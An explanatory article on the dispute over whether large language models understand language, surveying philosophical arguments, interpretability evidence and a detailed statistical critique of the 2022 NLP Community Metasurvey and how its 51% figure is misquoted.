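# Expert consensus and authority in disputes over what AI systems understand

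## The dispute over machine understanding and what a claim of expert agreement asserts

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand anything is an old question in philosophy and computer science, and it became a public argument once chatbots such as ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation. The argument is mainly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. People on both sides often cite experts, such as a survey of researchers or the opinion of a famous scientist. How strongly such a citation supports their position depends on who the experts are and what they agree on, which in turn depends on what they mean by "understand".

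In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) rejected the idea of settling the question "Can machines think?" by counting opinions. He considered starting from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", but reasoned that if common usage fixes those meanings, then both the meaning of the question and its answer should be sought in "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd.

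In this remark, Turing was rejecting only one way to answer the question, which is to define its words by how people use them and then count the users. Such a poll measures speech habits, which can change even if no machine does. His objection does not apply to a poll of specialists on a well-specified factual question. Turing replaced the vague question with a more precise one based on the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

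Turing made two forecasts, one about machines and one about people. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected word use and "general educated opinion" to change so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Turing predicted this change in opinion but did not offer it as evidence that machines think.

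### How developers train an LLM

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network an internet-sized collection of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the network estimates

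P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. An algorithm compares the estimate with the token that really came next and nudges the weights to shrink the error, over and over, across trillions of words. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which every layer updates the numbers that stand for one token with information from the others. That is how the "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" gets linked to "class".

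Pretraining yields a system that can continue text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In post-training, the second stage, developers train it on example prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They also train the most capable models to write out intermediate steps before answering. To produce text, the model generates a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

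Nothing in this recipe mentions understanding, and it is tempting to conclude that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, and it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. (Evolution selected brains for reproductive success, which tells nobody whether brains can do algebra.)

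The opposite inference, from fluent text to a mind behind it, is no safer. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA fooled people in the 1960s with very simple methods, and researchers now use "Eliza effect" for people's tendency to attribute understanding to anything that talks a little like a person. Tests with right and wrong answers help less than one would hope. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a benchmark in which a system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores, but one research group noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the correct answers. When researchers altered the items to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. Later models are much stronger than BERT, but a correct answer still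 doesn't show how the system reached it. Failures are ambiguous too, since a system can have an ability and still fail because of some unrelated feature of the test.

### Four senses of "understand"

People in this dispute use the one word for at least four different things.

Some people use "understanding" to mean reliable performance. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) defines this precisely. It treats a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and scores every answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade (0.7, for example) and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0. For a system to have a 95% chance of avoiding ridiculous answers on 100 random questions, its chance of giving one on each question must be no more than about 1 in 2,000. "I don't know" is an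 allowed answer and sometimes the best one. By this standard, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the LLMs of 2024 understood only very narrow subjects, such as the capital cities of countries. They also hold that examining a system's internal workings adds nothing to this judgment.

Others mean a grasp of how words connect to the world. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to convey, and understanding as the process of recovering the intent from the expression. Intents are about something outside language, as "Open the window!" is about a window. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen similarly said that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way ChatGPT is not.

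In a further sense, a system understands a subject if it has an internal structure that mirrors how the parts of the subject relate and uses that structure to produce its answers. When the subject is a part of the world and how it changes, researchers call this structure a world model. A system can perform well even when its world model is inaccurate, as Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues found when they trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its output, according to the Harvard Gazette, contained nonexistent roads and diagonal jumps across the grid.

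Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean the conscious experience of grasping something. Mitchell and Krakauer report the example of a tickle, which an LLM can write about but has never felt. On this view, understanding the word means mapping it to a sensation. Not everyone accepts that understanding requires experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, one could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

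### The two camps

Mitchell and Krakauer write that until recently AI researchers were in "general agreement" that their systems did not understand data as humans do. Face recognition software, for example, does not understand that faces are parts of bodies. LLMs ended that agreement, and language researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost exactly in half on whether a text-only model could ever understand.

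Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps. One holds that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. Its members point to the quality of the text and to benchmark scores. After conversations with Google's LaMDA model, Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that such systems understand many concepts "in a very real sense". The other camp holds that the models have no experience of the world and no mental models of it, so training on text has taught them the form of language without the meaning. Its members attribute the impression that models understand to the Eliza effect and to poor human intuition about what statistics can do at this scale. The two positions are not entirely distinct. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, whom Mitchell and Krakauer quote for the sceptical side, wrote that these systems are doomed to "a shallow understanding", which seems to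 grant them some understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer lean towards the sceptics' view of the systems of 2022. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts, which are compressed mental models of causes that let people generalise from little data. But they take seriously the possibility that enormous systems of correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding, which neither camp was arguing for. They also thought the psychological tests then available could not settle the question, because those tests rely on assumptions about human minds that may not hold for an LLM.

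### The arguments against

The best-known argument is older than LLMs. The philosopher John Searle published it in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules Searle passes out correct answers, and the people outside take the room to contain a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the reasoning in three steps:

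1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program and not understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

The most common reply is that Searle is only the processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk outside, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block responded that the result would be something like two persons in one head, one of whom understands Chinese. Others grant that the room lacks understanding but propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one.

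The argument assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly, so no improvement in LLMs can count against it. Anyone who accepts that step 2 shows a lack of understanding has already decided that "understanding" does not mean performance.

Bender and Koller made an argument about language models in particular. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that, and A accepts the reply because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear chases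 A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot connect the word "sticks" to the objects, so the impersonation fails. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning, however much form it sees.

Bender and Koller's argument has two limits. First, it covers systems trained only to predict strings, and they explicitly exclude systems whose training data specify relations of meaning or link text to something else, such as photographs. Post-training may be enough to exclude a modern chatbot too. Millière and Buckner report an argument that when people reward answers for factual accuracy, training selects for internal states that track the world. The second limit comes from the philosophy of reference. On Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's account, a name refers to its object through a chain of past uses, so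 someone who knows almost nothing about the object can still refer to it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that an LLM's words may refer in the same way, inheriting their reference from the people who wrote the training text. Critics reply that a speaker must also intend to go on using the name as others did, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the sceptical view its slogan by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. They wrote that a model stitches together sequences of words it has seen before, based on the odds of one following another and "without any reference to meaning". The most durable part of their argument is their explanation of why readers feel otherwise. People automatically interpret any text by imagining the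 author's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no author. Their description of the mechanism has held up less well. They called the stitching haphazard, but researchers who have since studied the internal workings of LLMs have found a good deal of order.

### The arguments in favour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from performance in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*. They point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. Instead, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they ask that machines be treated the same way. Their conclusion is about general intelligence, with understanding as part of the case. They sort the evidence into three tiers. As Erika Johnson summarises them for the University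 of California, the lowest requires adequate conversation, the next expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest revolutionary discoveries. They judged that leading LLMs already met the lower two. The evidence on conversation is strong. In March 2025 researchers reported that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time, which is well past the mark Turing set and more often than they took the actual humans for human.

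The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments at Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would behave just as well, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, and LLMs are nothing like one, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only so much. Maudlin's conceptual point still holds. Inferring a mind from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which ought to use all available evidence, including how the thing came to exist. Similarly, a shopper can usually tell by looking that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a town full of people who make convincing fake fruit.

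That is a reason to examine the internal workings of models, as interpretability research does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) base the other main argument for machine understanding on the results of this research in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be the grasping of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it. The most basic is having a concept, which connects the many appearances of one thing. The second is tracking facts about the world, and the highest is finding a principle that unifies many facts.

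Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now several generations old. In 2024 researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a "feature", that switched on for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, for paraphrases and even for photographs. It reached full strength only for that bridge. To test whether the feature was merely correlated with the topic or also affected the model's output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature helps cause what the model writes.

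Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking" as an example of a network learning principles. In grokking, a network that has only memorised its training examples for a long time abruptly begins to solve new ones, typically while its internal workings become simpler. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these networks only store fragments.

The evidence is most mixed on world models. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and that when they flipped one square in this internal representation, the network's next move became legal for the altered board. Closer study suggested that a loose collection of local rules, some conflicting, maintains the representation. Beckmann and Queloz accept that crude and sophisticated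 mechanisms coexist in one model, and they would rather ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether LLMs as a class understand. Their evidence bears directly on understanding as internal structure, much less on understanding as contact with the world, and hardly at all on understanding as conscious experience.

### The four parts of a consensus claim

A complete claim of expert consensus specifies four things: the group of experts, the proposition they agree on, how much agreement counts as consensus, and the date. The invented but typical sentence "experts agree that AI does not understand" specifies none of these.

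In a claim that experts agree, "experts" could mean the people who build LLMs, philosophers of mind, linguists, or everyone with a doctorate in a related field. These groups have different training and may well give different answers. If the claim rests on a survey, the people who answered are also not the same as the target population, the group whose opinion the survey is supposed to describe.

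Each part of the proposition is vague. "AI" covers both spam filters and the newest LLMs. "Understand" has at least the four senses above, and a researcher could consistently answer yes for performance and no for conscious grasp. "Does not" can mean that no present system understands but a future one will, or that machines understand but not as humans do.

The claim that experts agree does not specify how many of them do. Suppose that of 100 experts, 55 say AI does not understand, 25 say it does, and 20 are unsure. A writer could accurately report that most experts deny that AI understands, that 69% of those with a view deny it, or that nearly half of all the experts do not deny it. Whether any of these figures amounts to a consensus depends on a threshold that someone should have set before counting.

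A present-tense claim like "AI does not understand" leaves out when it was made. An expert who said this in 2020 was talking about systems like BERT, and may or may not say the same of a model from 2026.

The completed sentence might read, "In a survey in May 2026, 82% of the 400 philosophers of mind who replied said that no LLM then available was conscious." This example is also invented, and it is less striking, but a reader could check a claim like this and would know what it leaves open.

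Even careful scholars make incomplete claims of expert agreement. Millière and Buckner write of an "emerging consensus" among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious. They give a population, a proposition and a rough date, but no threshold for consensus. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that "most researchers" are circumspect about understanding in LLMs, but they give no count, and the scepticism they mean ranges from mild doubt to flat dismissal. The looseness is most obvious in journalism. The subheading of a Harvard Gazette article attributes to "experts" the view that AI is "not thinking like humans (yet)". Vafa, one of those experts, says in the article that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would even mean for something to understand.

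## How the 2022 survey of language researchers produced a half-and-half split

The even split among language researchers that Mitchell and Krakauer cite comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey. NLP stands for natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Eleven researchers, most of them at New York University, ran the survey in May and June 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) reported that 51% of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language, at least in principle, and 49% thought it could not.

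The survey was a "metasurvey" because respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would share each view. Michael and colleagues took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers polled philosophers about philosophy and about each other's views. Researchers mostly learn what their field thinks from invited talks, panels and social media, which Michael and colleagues believed favour voices that are already prominent or controversial. They wanted a count instead, though they wrote that the issues "cannot be resolved by majority vote".

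### The statements and the answer scale

The survey team looked for issues that NLP researchers often discuss and disagree about in public, particularly ones where people seem to see themselves as a minority or take their own view for granted. They brainstormed a long list, voted on it and kept roughly 30. In February and March 2022 the lead author, Julian Michael, tested the questionnaire on about 26 people in six pilot rounds, and the team reworded it based on their comments. The final version had 32 statements for people to agree or disagree with.

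The survey's designers looked for controversies, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But this did not guarantee a near-tie on any one statement, including the one about understanding. Of those who took a side, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmark scores, and 89% agreed that NLP research had so far been good for the world on balance.

Three of the 32 statements concerned understanding. One was that some generative model (one that produces text) trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Another made the same claim about a multimodal model, which also learns from images, sensor data or the like. The third was that a model's performance on text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well it understands language.

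Respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The survey had no neutral option because its designers wanted people to work out which side they were on. The designers asked anyone with even a slight leaning to pick one of the weak answers, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of weak disagreement. People who couldn't choose could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer.

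The published percentages leave out everyone who took one of these exits, and they add the weak answers to the strong ones. "51% agreed" therefore means 51% of those who took a side, including people who were nearly on the fence. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 10 agree, 38 weakly agree, 36 weakly disagree, 10 disagree and 6 opt out. The reported figure is 48 out of 94, or 51%. Now suppose that 46 agree, 2 weakly agree, 2 weakly disagree, 44 disagree and 6 opt out. The figure is 51% again, though the first group is mostly unsure and the second is at war with itself. (Both groups are invented. The paper's charts show the real breakdown, but people who quote the result usually give only the total.)

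The survey also left "understand" undefined. Its designers thought any definition would beg the question or strike some respondents as plainly wrong, so they asked respondents to use the word the way they themselves thought the NLP community should use it. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder and said they would have preferred a fixed definition, but only 3–5% called any of the three statements ill-posed.

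Because of this choice, each answer combines an opinion about what models trained on text could do with an opinion about what "understand" ought to mean, and the results can't be used to separate the two. Two respondents who use the word in different senses could agree on every fact about LLMs and still give opposite answers. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as "non-trivial."

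Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may have answered to show where they stood. They suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher tired of hype, for example, might tick "disagree" mainly to side with the sceptics. The wording could also have affected the answers, because every respondent saw each statement phrased in the same direction. Michael and colleagues considered showing a random half of respondents a negated version, but decided that it would complicate the analysis. We therefore don't know how many would have agreed that no text-only model could ever understand language, and the share might not have been 49%.

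### Who answered

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the preceding three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. This group could be counted from publication records, and respondents had a definite set of people to make predictions about. The definition includes a doctoral student with two recent papers at these venues but excludes a philosopher of language with none.

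The survey was open to anyone online rather than sent to a random sample of this population. The organizers advertised it on Twitter, in Slack channels, in an email to ACL members, and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also personally invited 568 of the most prolific authors, and offered to give $10 to charity for each response.

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 reported enough recent papers to belong to the target population, and all the published results cover only those 327. The authors counted 6,323 qualifying people using the ACL's online archive, so about 5% of the target population answered.

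Respondents differed from the field in ways the authors could partly check. More than three-quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP, and 37% had heard about the survey there. The authors had no figure for Twitter use in the whole target population, but thought it was probably a large source of bias. They also compared where respondents lived with where the ACL's members lived. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of members. Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members, and China alone for 3% of respondents and 9% of members. The authors noticed the shortage of Chinese responses while the survey was still open. One of them posted the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat, and they emailed many of the most published authors individually, but these efforts brought in few responses from Asia.

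Most respondents also came from universities (73%, against 22% from industry), and many were senior. The preprint of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that students made up 35% of respondents, compared with 53% of ACL members. That gap may be harmless, since many student members won't yet have two papers, so they weren't in the target population.

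### What they answered

The table gives the results for the three statements on understanding and for three others, along with the average of what respondents predicted.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| A multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
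| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Support rose by 16 points when the model could learn from data such as images and sensor readings as well as text. So at least 16% of respondents, roughly, accepted that a multimodal model could understand language without accepting it for a text-only one. (The figure is rough because slightly different people opted out of each question.) One would expect this position from anyone persuaded by Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which covers only systems trained on the form of language. But a third of those who took a side rejected the multimodal statement as well.

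The low figure for text-only tests is harder to interpret. At least 15% of respondents thought a model could come to understand language from text alone but did not think text-only tests could measure how well it understood. These views are compatible, since someone who remembers BERT's reliance on cue words could believe that understanding is possible but doubt that correct answers reveal it.

Agreement also differed widely between groups. On the text-only statement, 58% of men and 37% of women agreed, as did 61% of respondents living in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. Men were also twice as likely as women (43% to 21%) to think that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some of these groups are small. The survey had 81 women in the target population, so their 37% has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the gaps are still larger than chance would plausibly produce.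 Michael and colleagues report the differences but don't try to explain them.

Most of the Americans said yes and more than two-thirds of the Europeans said no, so the overall figure of 51% depends a good deal on how many of each answered.

Respondents' other opinions predicted their answer better than their gender or country did. Rank correlations run from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orderings). Agreement that a text-only model could understand language had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the view that recent progress was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, and −0.38 with the view that NLP would need explicit representations of linguistic structure. Its correlation with living in the United States was 0.22.

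"What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" uses this pattern to sketch an "LM optimist" and an "LM pessimist" (LM for language model), who resemble the two camps that Mitchell and Krakauer describe. It adds that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individual researchers do not sort cleanly into camps. The single cluster of opinions that best accounted for differences between respondents explained only 11.7% of the variation. In the table, 51% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, but only 17% thought scaling could solve any important problem in NLP. At least about a third therefore held the optimists' view of understanding without the strong view of scaling that is supposed to go with it.

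### Sampling error, non-response and reweighting

Two calculations help show how reliable the 51% figure is, one for sampling error and the other for the overrepresentation of Americans.

Suppose the authors had picked 327 names at random from the target population and every one of them had answered. Chance would still have made the sample differ a little from the population. The usual 95% margin of error is

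1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the proportion who agreed and n is the number of people. With p = 0.51 and n = 327 this is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 327) ≈ 0.054, or about 5 points. In 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way, the sample's figure would fall within about 5 points of the population's. The survey result would then be compatible with anything from about 46% to 56%, so on this calculation alone nobody can tell which side had the majority.

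The calculation assumes that the sample was random, that everyone sampled responded, and that all 327 respondents took a side. The last assumption makes little difference, because fewer than 20% opted out of any one question, and losing a fifth of the sample would widen the margin of error only to about 6 points. The other two are false, because people chose whether to take part and about 95% of the target population did not.

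Non-response can do far more damage than chance. Write the population's true level of agreement as

0.05 × (agreement among those who answered) + 0.95 × (agreement among those who did not).

The overall figure would be 51% if non-respondents agreed at the same rate as respondents, but 41.5% if only 41% of them agreed. It depends almost entirely on the views of the 95% who did not respond, which cannot be calculated from the 327 responses. A larger survey with the same recruitment would shrink the 5-point margin of error but would not correct for non-response.

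What analysts can do is correct for differences they know about. Reweighting means counting some groups' answers for more and others' for less, so that each group has the share it has in the population. Americans were 58% of respondents and 61% of them agreed. For the total to come out at 51%, agreement among everyone else must have been

(51 − 0.58 × 61) / 0.42 ≈ 37%.

Now give Americans the 35% share that they have among ACL members:

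0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37 ≈ 45%.

A narrow majority for yes becomes a modest majority for no, and nobody has changed their mind.

This correction uses ACL members as a stand-in for recently published authors, who are a different group. It also depends on the American respondents being typical of American authors, and the non-American respondents being typical of authors everywhere else. The assumption about non-Americans is the weaker of these two, because most non-American respondents were not from Asia. Asia and the Pacific account for a quarter of ACL members, but only about 26 respondents lived there. The correction gives more weight to everyone outside the United States, including Europeans, but it cannot add the opinions of Chinese researchers who never took the survey.

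Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the responses for several reasons. They had reliable figures on the make-up of the ACL's membership, but not of the target population. Giving more weight to groups with few respondents would mostly have amplified noise. The few respondents in Asia were also probably unusual for their region, so correcting for geography might have worsened some other, unmeasured bias. They instead published the unweighted numbers alongside a list of likely biases.

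That seems the right decision for the published figures, but the exercise still helps test how fragile they are. It shows that the survey can't establish a majority on either side, though the field is clearly divided whether agreement is 51% or 45%. For agreement in the whole population to be as low as 20%, only about 18% of non-respondents could have agreed, well below even the European figure of 31%. Non-response could conceivably be that selective, but this is unlikely, because using Twitter and having time for surveys would have to be strongly related to researchers' views on the question.

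### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

Each group of statements ended with meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict what percentage of the target population would agree or weakly agree with each statement. They chose from five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Each choice counted as the middle of its range when the predictions were averaged, so "40–60%" became 50%.

Respondents predicted, on average, that 49% would agree with the text-only statement, two points below the actual result. The survey paper concludes that the community knew the question was controversial. It advises researchers on both sides to stop taking their own answer for granted when writing for a broad NLP audience, because about half of the readers will reject it.

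The survey's strong claim about scaling was that existing techniques, scaled up with data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did, the largest prediction error in the survey. They also underestimated their colleagues' interest in neighbouring sciences by 29 points and their discontent with benchmarks by 23.

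The accurate prediction on understanding deserves less credit than it seems to, because a near-tie is the easiest result to predict by accident. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will probably pick the middle range. If everybody did that for every statement, the average prediction would always be 50%, which would be accurate on understanding and far off on scaling. The survey paper lists this pull towards the middle as a possible source of error. It can't fully explain the predictions, because the averages ranged from 35% to 73% across the survey, and individual predictions about scaling varied widely.

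Respondents predicted the views of all 6,323 people in the target population, but the authors scored those predictions against the answers of the 327 who responded. If those 327 were unrepresentative, some of the predictions may have been more accurate than they appeared. The sample included few industry researchers, and people associate enthusiasm for scaling with industry. This could explain part of the error on scaling, but hardly all of it. For the prediction of 47% to be correct, nearly half of the non-respondents would have to hold a view that only 17% of respondents held.

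These errors are a problem for anyone who writes about "what the field thinks" without a count. A researcher who told a journalist in mid-2022 that NLP was evenly divided over the power of scaling would have been an insider, reporting in good faith what the average insider believed, and would have been wrong by 30 points. Confidence was no guide to accuracy either. In the preprint, Michael and colleagues report that respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average, the worst result of any group. The best group, at 18.5 points, had called themselves only "slightly confident". (The width of the ranges could account for up to 10 points of any single miss.)

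Bourget and Chalmers, whom the preprint quotes, suspected that the received wisdom in a field often rests on what most people think most people think. If researchers wrongly suppose that a view is dominant, those who doubt it may keep quiet, and the mistaken belief can persist because everyone hears less doubt than there is. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic for fear that reviewers won't value it. They also describe authors who spend pages defending a position that most readers already hold, or who build on a premise that they wrongly think is settled.

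A claim about expert opinion made without a count, such as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's remark about "most researchers", is an informal answer to a meta-question. It may well be correct, but it reflects an informed person's impression of the field, and in this survey such impressions were typically off by almost 20 points.

### How the result changes when people quote it

The statement about text-only models is much weaker than it looks in most summaries. Agreeing with it means accepting only that some such model, which need not exist yet, could have some nontrivial kind of understanding if given enough data and computing power. A researcher could think that GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, understood nothing and still agree, because a vastly larger successor might.

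Michael and colleagues, who ran the survey, were the first to loosen its wording. Their charts label the statement "LMs understand language", and the abstract of the version published at the ACL's 2023 meeting lists "whether language models understand language" among the questions that split respondents in half. Respondents saw only the full statements, as the preprint notes, but a reader who stops at the abstract will naturally assume the question was about models that existed at the time.

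The technology news site The Decoder went further in *Where AI researchers agree*, which keeps the conditions about data and computing power but changes the question to one about "models like GPT-3". It reports that 51% think such models could understand language and that 49% "see no signs of this". The survey had not asked whether respondents saw signs of understanding. The 49% had rejected the possibility of it, which is a far stronger position than seeing no evidence of understanding in the models of the day.

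The survey gives only an upper limit on the share of respondents who thought the models of 2022 understood language. Anyone who thought that GPT-3 already understood language in a non-trivial sense should have agreed that some text-only model could. So at most 51% could consistently have held that view of GPT-3, and the real share may have been much smaller. At least 49% were committed to denying it. Saying that "half of NLP researchers think that LLMs understand language" wrongly presents the upper limit as an estimate.

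Mitchell and Krakauer quote the statement in full and correctly introduce it as a question about whether LLMs could "ever, in principle" understand language. Their percentages match the published paper, but they write "Of 480 people responding", when the percentages describe the 327 respondents in the target population, minus the few who took no side. The slip is easy to make, because the paper gives both numbers in one sentence, and it doesn't affect their argument. But it makes the survey look slightly more precise than it was (480 people would have a margin of about 4.5 points) and counts 153 people whose answers were set aside. The Decoder makes a related mistake by saying that the 480 participants were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The 5% is 327 out of 6,323. If all 480 had qualified, they would have been nearly 8%.

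An early citation, in Moore's *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022), avoided these problems by using the survey only to show that language understanding and scaling are "much debated" questions in NLP. Moore thinks it is generally a mistake to say that models understand, and argues for this from the gap between human and model understanding, without citing either half of the respondents as support.

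In May and June 2022, 327 recently published NLP researchers volunteered for a survey, and 51% of those who took a side agreed that some text-only model could in principle understand language in a non-trivial sense. The date is the easiest detail to omit, and it may now be the most important. Michael and colleagues collected these answers about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time their paper appeared in 2023, they were already asking how opinions might have changed since GPT-4. Later surveys used different questions and respondents, so their results cannot simply replace the 51%, which reflects what a few hundred researchers thought when the debate centered on GPT-3.

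## How the answer changes with the question and the people asked

Two surveys of AI researchers from 2026 deal with where the technology is heading. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflects what the field thinks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These worries don't show what researchers think about machine understanding, because someone could want to slow down either because they think the systems understand so much or because they think people rely on systems that understand nothing.

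The surveys closest to the dispute over understanding are older and asked different questions. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers from several fields whether systems like ChatGPT are intelligent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community about the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match people in all areas. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey (Bourget and Chalmers) asked philosophers about Searle's Chinese room and about conscious machines. The table shows their results beside those of the 2022 survey of language researchers.

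| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, late 2020 | Academic philosophers | Does the Chinese room understand? | 18% yes, 67% no |
| PhilPapers, late 2020 | Academic philosophers | Are some current AI systems conscious? | 3% yes, 82% no |
| PhilPapers, late 2020 | Academic philosophers | Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39% yes, 27% no |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, May–June 2022 | 327 recently published NLP researchers | Could some text-only model "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense"? | 51% of those who took a side agreed |
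| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | 303 researchers from several fields | "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?" | 29% agreed |
| Højer and colleagues, November 2024–January 2025 | The same 303 | "Which of the criteria of intelligence are lacking" in current LLM systems? | 36% ticked language understanding |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Those of 475 respondents who chose the topic | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |

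A writer can use this table to argue that experts are sceptical by citing the 67% or the 76%, or by restating the 29% as 71% of researchers denying that LLMs are intelligent. The same writer could argue the opposite by citing the 51%, or by noting that only 36% listed understanding as something LLMs lack. Each number is accurate, and all describe opinion about systems much older than those of late 2026.

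### Intelligence and understanding in one survey

Højer and colleagues wanted to know what researchers mean by "intelligence", a word that papers in the field use constantly and seldom define. They advertised their questionnaire on Bluesky, LinkedIn and academic mailing lists, and passed it around research groups they knew. Since they had no fixed target population, there is no response rate to calculate. Most respondents worked in North America or north-western Europe, and 240 of the 303 were in academia. Another 86 people started the questionnaire without finishing it, and many of them left just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even people who volunteer for a survey on intelligence find it hard to say what they mean by the word. (Some were presumably just busy.)

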